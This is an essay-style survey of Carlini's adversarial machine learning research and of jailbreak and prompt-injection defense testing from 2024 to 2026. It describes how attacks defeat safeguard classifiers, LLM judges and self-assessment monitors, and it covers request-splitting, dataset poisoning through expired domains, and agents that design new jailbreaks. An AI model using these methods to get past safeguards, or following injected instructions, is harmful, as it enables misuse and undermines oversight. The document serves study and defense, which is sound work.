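Adversarial examples don't fit the custom, because there is nothing to patch. Carlini told Machine Learning Street Talk that researchers had worked on them for ten years and another 90 days would not help. He might warn a company out of courtesy, and the company might add a filter against that attack, but the underlying weakness would remain. He compared this to discovering a new way to make a dangerous pathogen, which a disclosure period would not make safe. He leaned somewhat toward the practice in software security, admitted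 that this was because he came from there, and expected the field to agree on rules within a year or two.

One objection is that publishing attacks helps people who want to use them. Carlini thinks research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) gave DeepMind's growing reluctance to approve such papers as a reason for leaving. He told Latent Space that if the best known attack is public, people can at least defend against that one. Otherwise, someone might find it, keep it secret for a few months and then try it on everything. He also told Security Cryptography Whatever that where no fix exists, he at least wants people to know the risk they are accepting. They can then avoid using an unreliable model for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

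These are good reasons, but they are in tension with the claim that attackers would find the flaw anyway. By Carlini's own measure, a paper's value depends on how many months pass between its publication and the time someone else would have found the flaw. During those same months, a criminal who could not have found the attack can use it. Coordinated disclosure addresses this by giving the defender the information before the public. When there is no fix, both sides get the information on the same day, and whether publishing helps depends on which side can do more with it.

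For most of the defenses Carlini has broken, it is easy to decide how to disclose the attack. A research prototype such as Sabre has no users to endanger, and telling its authors first mainly gives them a chance to find mistakes in the attack. Glaze had many users, and advance notice helped its developers protect new pictures but not old ones. The decision is hard when a widely used language model has a flaw that nobody can repair, and the rules Carlini was waiting for would have to cover that case.

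Researchers can also be open about flaws without releasing every tool that finds them. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos, to security researchers, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought was necessary.

### Attacks nobody would use

Carlini himself has raised another objection, that much of the field studied attacks no one would bother to carry out. Most papers on image classifiers let the attacker make only slight changes to a particular picture, a limit that real attackers rarely face. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a website's filter can crop it, add a border or use a different picture.

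Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* adds that the defenses can make simpler attacks easier while strengthening the model against ones that take more effort. An attacker who only needs the model to make some mistake can submit ordinary pictures until it gets one wrong. As an invented example, suppose an undefended model classifies about 95% of ordinary pictures correctly and a defended one about 87%. The attacker would need an average of 20 tries against the undefended model and about 8 against the defended one.

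In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) gave three reasons to study adversarial machine learning: to make models more robust in general, to help them withstand the worst possible attack, and to help them withstand practical attacks. He contrasted nine years of little progress on robustness with the progress in image generation, where models by 2022 could produce a convincing picture of a corgi on a bicycle in Times Square. He also compared the field with cryptography. The AES cipher was "basically perfect" after six years, but after more than six years machine-learning researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

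Carlini also described some progress in the talk. He said that researchers had become very good at evaluating defenses when they tried hard, and that he was most surprised by proofs of some robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But one of his slides read, "Who even is the adversary here?" He thought the field still had a chance with practical attacks, and wanted more work on attacking and defending systems that people use.

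He later conceded more, telling Latent Space that GPT-4 would be much the same if research on attacking machine learning had never existed. He had opened many of his talks with a picture of a cat that a model classifies as guacamole after small changes. In his 2025 essay on language models, he joked about that picture and said he knew nobody who cared about the problem. He did not regret the years he had spent on it, because the field had learned a lot.

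Carlini defends the early work by arguing that security researchers need a head start. Before anyone relied on machine-learning models, he said, there were no real systems to attack, so researchers could either wait or guess what future systems would look like. Some of the guesses would be wrong. But he thought the field should have changed course once machine learning started to work, and that it mostly had not.

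Carlini changed course himself by going through about ten things that could go wrong with each new system, most of which usually turn out not to matter. One problem that did matter involved LAION-400M, a list of web addresses for pictures used to train image models. The pictures themselves stay on other people's sites, and some of those sites' domain names had expired. Carlini and his colleagues could buy those names and put any pictures they liked at the listed addresses. Anyone who downloaded the collection afterward would train on those pictures. This took almost no mathematics, and a real attacker could have done it.

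The objection is right about part of Carlini's record. By his own rule, the attacks on image defenses did less to protect people than they seemed to at the time. But they showed that researchers' tests were unreliable, which is useful to know whether or not anyone ever attacks a real system with an altered image. This finding was most useful early on, which fits Carlini's remark that the subject no longer needs such papers.

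### Whether the motive matters

Someone could accept all of these results and still think badly of a person who enjoyed producing them. The enjoyment is irrelevant to the technical results, because anyone with Sabre's code can make Carlini's one-line change and get the same number, whatever his motive for publishing it.

Motive matters more for choices that can't be checked by running code, such as which defenses to attack and how long to wait before publishing. A person who likes breaking things may choose easy targets and make a field look worse than it is. The 2018 study of ICLR defenses avoided this problem by testing every paper that met its criteria. Most of Carlini's attacks on single defenses had no such safeguard, so they are good evidence about those defenses but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

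Carlini's choices about what not to work on are harder to check. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that he could not think of an attack he had found and then kept quiet because of the harm it might do. He explained that he avoids morally doubtful ideas from the start. In *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019*, Carlini (2024) described keeping a file of possible projects and picking whichever looked most interesting, exciting or important at the time. If harmful projects are ruled out before that choice, it is by Carlini's own judgment, and someone who loves puzzles has a reason to judge an interesting project leniently.

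Even a researcher who builds a defense because they sincerely want to protect people has a reason to test it leniently, and if it fails, the people who trusted it get hurt.

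## Testing defenses of language models, 2024 to 2026

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, so a model that refuses a direct question can look aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. In remarks that Willison (2024) posted that September, Carlini compared such models with the image defenses he had spent years breaking. He said that GPT-4 refuses to say how to kill all humans, but that there are countless ways to rephrase the question so that it answers. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years on a far simpler problem, labeling an altered picture correctly, and had made very little progress. He told his audience that they had a harder problem and maybe less time to solve it.

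A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. When a model refuses one wording of a request, a tester learns little about how it will respond to other wordings, just as researchers learned little about an image classifier when it survived a weak attack. This comparison is about evidence and does not imply that the model has harmful aims of its own.

### Why language models are harder to test

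In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a position paper that Carlini co-wrote, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explained why language model defenses are hard to test. An attack on an image classifier succeeded if the classifier chose the wrong label and no pixel had changed by more than a fixed amount. Attacks on language models have no equivalent of either condition. Nobody has formally defined a harmful answer, and non-experts struggle to judge whether instructions for a bomb would work. An attacker can also type anything, at any length, over many turns.

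Attacks on language models are also harder to find automatically. Gradient descent suits images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word cannot be changed by a small amount. A search also needs a number to optimize, and nobody can write a formula for harm, so researchers have used substitutes such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues described the resulting searches as close to random and said that people still found worse failures by hand.

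Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool a judge as they can any other model. A defense may also share the judge's mistakes. Suppose 100 attacks produce 20 harmful answers, and the judge recognizes 15 of them. If a developer installs the same judge as a filter, it blocks those 15 and lets the other five through. Because the judge also misses those five when scoring the defense, the developer reports an attack success rate of 0%.

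A prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model then follows them. These attacks are easier to score because a tester can check, for example, whether an assistant sent an email it should not have sent. But the test requires a realistic simulated office with tools and files, which is expensive to build. And when a company updates its model without announcing it, nobody else can repeat the test.

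Rando and colleagues also considered the objection that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than classifying images, because a language model never needs to give out a bomb recipe, whereas an image classifier must still recognize real guacamole. They replied that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They accepted that newer models were generally harder to attack, but said that performance against the worst attacks had barely improved. They warned that another decade of research might produce no meaningful progress.

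### Twelve defenses tested in 2025

In October 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most defenses of this kind had been tested only against fixed lists of old attack prompts, or against general-purpose attacks that nobody had adapted to them. The team considered this testing worse than that of image defenses a decade earlier.

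The researchers attacked the defenses with gradient methods, a language model trained by trial and error to write better attacks, a search that repeatedly altered promising prompts, and human testers. For each defense, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasizes the user's own request | Above 95% |
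| RPO | Adds an optimized safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate model to flag attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
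| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign. When the team ran a benchmark's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the rates were as low as 1%, so the same defense could look almost perfect or almost useless depending on the test.

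More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break some of the defenses, and they succeeded in every case the team evaluated. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the people collectively. The comparison favors the people because only one of them had to succeed, but a real system also faces many attackers.

The team picked the 12 defenses to cover a range of techniques, not at random. They used different benchmarks for different defenses, so PIGuard's 71% does not prove that it is the strongest. They also allowed the attacker a lot of computing power and gave the search each detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. The results show that a determined and well-informed attacker can get past these defenses, but not how much it would cost. Nasr and colleagues accepted that detectors are useful against unsophisticated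 attackers.

### Stronger defenses at Anthropic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were not among the 12, are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers according to written rules about what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the safeguards on a broad range of requests. Graders scored each answer by how many topics from a prepared list it covered, a more demanding standard than whether the model refused.

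Anthropic recruited testers for the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), with help from the security company HackerOne. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system. Outside testers have a stronger incentive to break a defense than its developers do.

More recent evidence comes from Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), company staff, governments and outside firms had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find one eventually, and said that narrower jailbreaks affected every safeguard in the industry. The statement was part of a dispute with the government, so Anthropic had an interest in making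 its safeguards look good.

*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, on 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models voted on each apparent success. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. The strongest adaptive attack, which tried many variations and pursued the promising ones, broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests (about 900) and Fable 5 on a smaller share.

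Models from other companies have also become harder to break. *SEMA-Auto* (October 2026) describes an automated attack that holds a conversation over several turns. On one benchmark, its first attempt succeeded 82.6% of the time, averaged over five models. But GPT-6 Astra and three other models with stronger safety training resisted every existing attack that needed no training, and every trained attack without a step the paper calls counter-training.

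These results are much better than those of the 12 defenses, and they support the view that developers are making progress. But they come largely from automated attacks, and in 2025 people were still better than programs at attacking models. Resisting automated attacks is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model is robust.

### Language models as attackers

If expert attackers are scarce, language models might do some of their work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether a model could break image-classifier defenses by itself. They started with 612,495 papers and ended with 51 working implementations of defenses from 46 papers. They added 24 course exercises that used real defenses rewritten to be simple and easy to analyze.

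The model receives a defense's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change them. It can write and run programs, look at the results and try again. It breaks the defense if the defense's accuracy on the altered pictures falls below half its ordinary accuracy. Carlini had done this job by hand for years, so a high score would mean a model could produce publishable research.

In the first version, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the 24 exercises but only 11 of the 51 real implementations. It got 31 of the real ones running usably and obtained a working gradient from 22, so most of its failures came before it could begin an attack. When a defense masked its gradients, the model never found the right fix. No model tested broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not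 have. Part of the gap between the exercises and the real code therefore came from old and messy software rather than stronger defenses.

The final paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reported higher scores. Several agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had broken 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations, so testing the two models only on exercises would have missed most of the improvement.

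Those scores come from models that are now well out of date. The best score on Cybench, a set of security exercises that Carlini and colleagues compared with their benchmark, rose from 12.5% to a reported 100% in two years (AI World, 2026). Cybench consists of puzzles, so the rise alone does not show that the gap with real code has closed.

*Claudini* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In it, AI research agents designed new attacks on language models that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods on tests of jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks also worked on other models and tasks, though the agents needed access to a model's internals to develop them. Even so, the result weakens Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A defense's developers could now run such an agent against it before publication, which would take far less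 effort than six months of a researcher's time.

### Carlini's move to Anthropic

Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, partly because of the disagreement over publishing. He had considered starting a security nonprofit, for which he had potential funders, and, briefly, becoming a professor. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence large models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people, the same reasoning as in "Why I attack." And the choice was easy to reverse, since he could leave after two months without wasting donors' money.

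He believed people at Anthropic shared his view that safety research should be public, though he acknowledged he might have received assurances that others would not get. "Never trust a company completely," he wrote. He planned to stay for a year but was still publishing with Anthropic in October 2026. He now has a stake in the reputation of some defenses that an independent attacker would want to test.

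His work there also extended to ordinary software. In 2026 Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic described how Claude Mythos Preview, which the company restricted to security researchers that April, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source programs. They called it a "watershed moment for security". AI World mentions reports of thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. The research group Epoch AI also judged the model much better than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses in code.

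Coordinated disclosure works for most software flaws because, unlike adversarial examples, they can be fixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page now links to a disclosure dashboard and a service that looks for flaws in open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. But a model that can find flaws would also help a criminal, which is why a jailbreak of such a model became a matter for the US government.

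### The Fable 5 dispute, June 2026

Fable 5 was a public model built on the more capable Mythos 5. On 12 June, within days of Fable 5's release, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Tom's Hardware reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic said the method essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, had seen the findings and agreed. Fortune (2026) reported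 that she told her followers it was "not a jailbreak" but a use that defenders need.

But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted, Tom's Hardware reported. The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so outsiders could not compare its reasons with Anthropic's account. Willison (2026) noted that Carlini was reportedly among the Anthropic staff who met Commerce Department officials on 15 June.

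The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

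The two sides disagreed about what counts as a harmful answer, which is the first difficulty that Rando and colleagues had described. The same list of flaws in a program helps its owner repair it and helps an intruder break in. The 99% figure also measures success against one known technique, and Nasr and colleagues had shown eight months earlier that such a result can be a poor guide to the next technique. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

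### Carlini's January 2025 forecast

In January 2025 Carlini predicted that models would remain vulnerable, so security would have to come from the system around them. Models have remained vulnerable so far. Even Anthropic, whose models did well in the 2026 tests, said in June that perfect resistance to jailbreaks did not appear possible for any company. But breaking the best models now takes more effort than Carlini implied in his 2024 remark about countless rephrasings.

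Anthropic has also adopted much of the second part. It said it aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very hard to develop, and to detect and stop the ones that worked. It keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, a policy it said had real drawbacks with customers.

One of the newer layers is self-assessment, which Carlini helped develop. After each answer, Claude receives a hidden instruction to judge whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared these judgments on Fable 5 with those of a stronger classifier. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers said it had uncovered large-scale misuse that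 other methods missed.

A false-positive rate of 1% can still produce many false alarms. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, then at these rates the system would flag 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 14 would be correct. Reviewers would depend heavily on the priority ratings. The 78% figure also measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any misuse that both methods miss. In addition, the model that does the checking is the same one the attacker has just jailbroken.

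Some protections do not depend on a model's judgment. For example, if an assistant can read a user's email and send replies, ordinary software can restrict it to addresses the user has approved. A hidden instruction to forward invoices to a stranger will then fail even if the model follows it, but the assistant must ask before it writes to anyone new. This works for many prompt injections because the harm comes from an action that software can block. With a jailbreak, the harm is often in the answer itself, and the layers that check answers are mostly models too.
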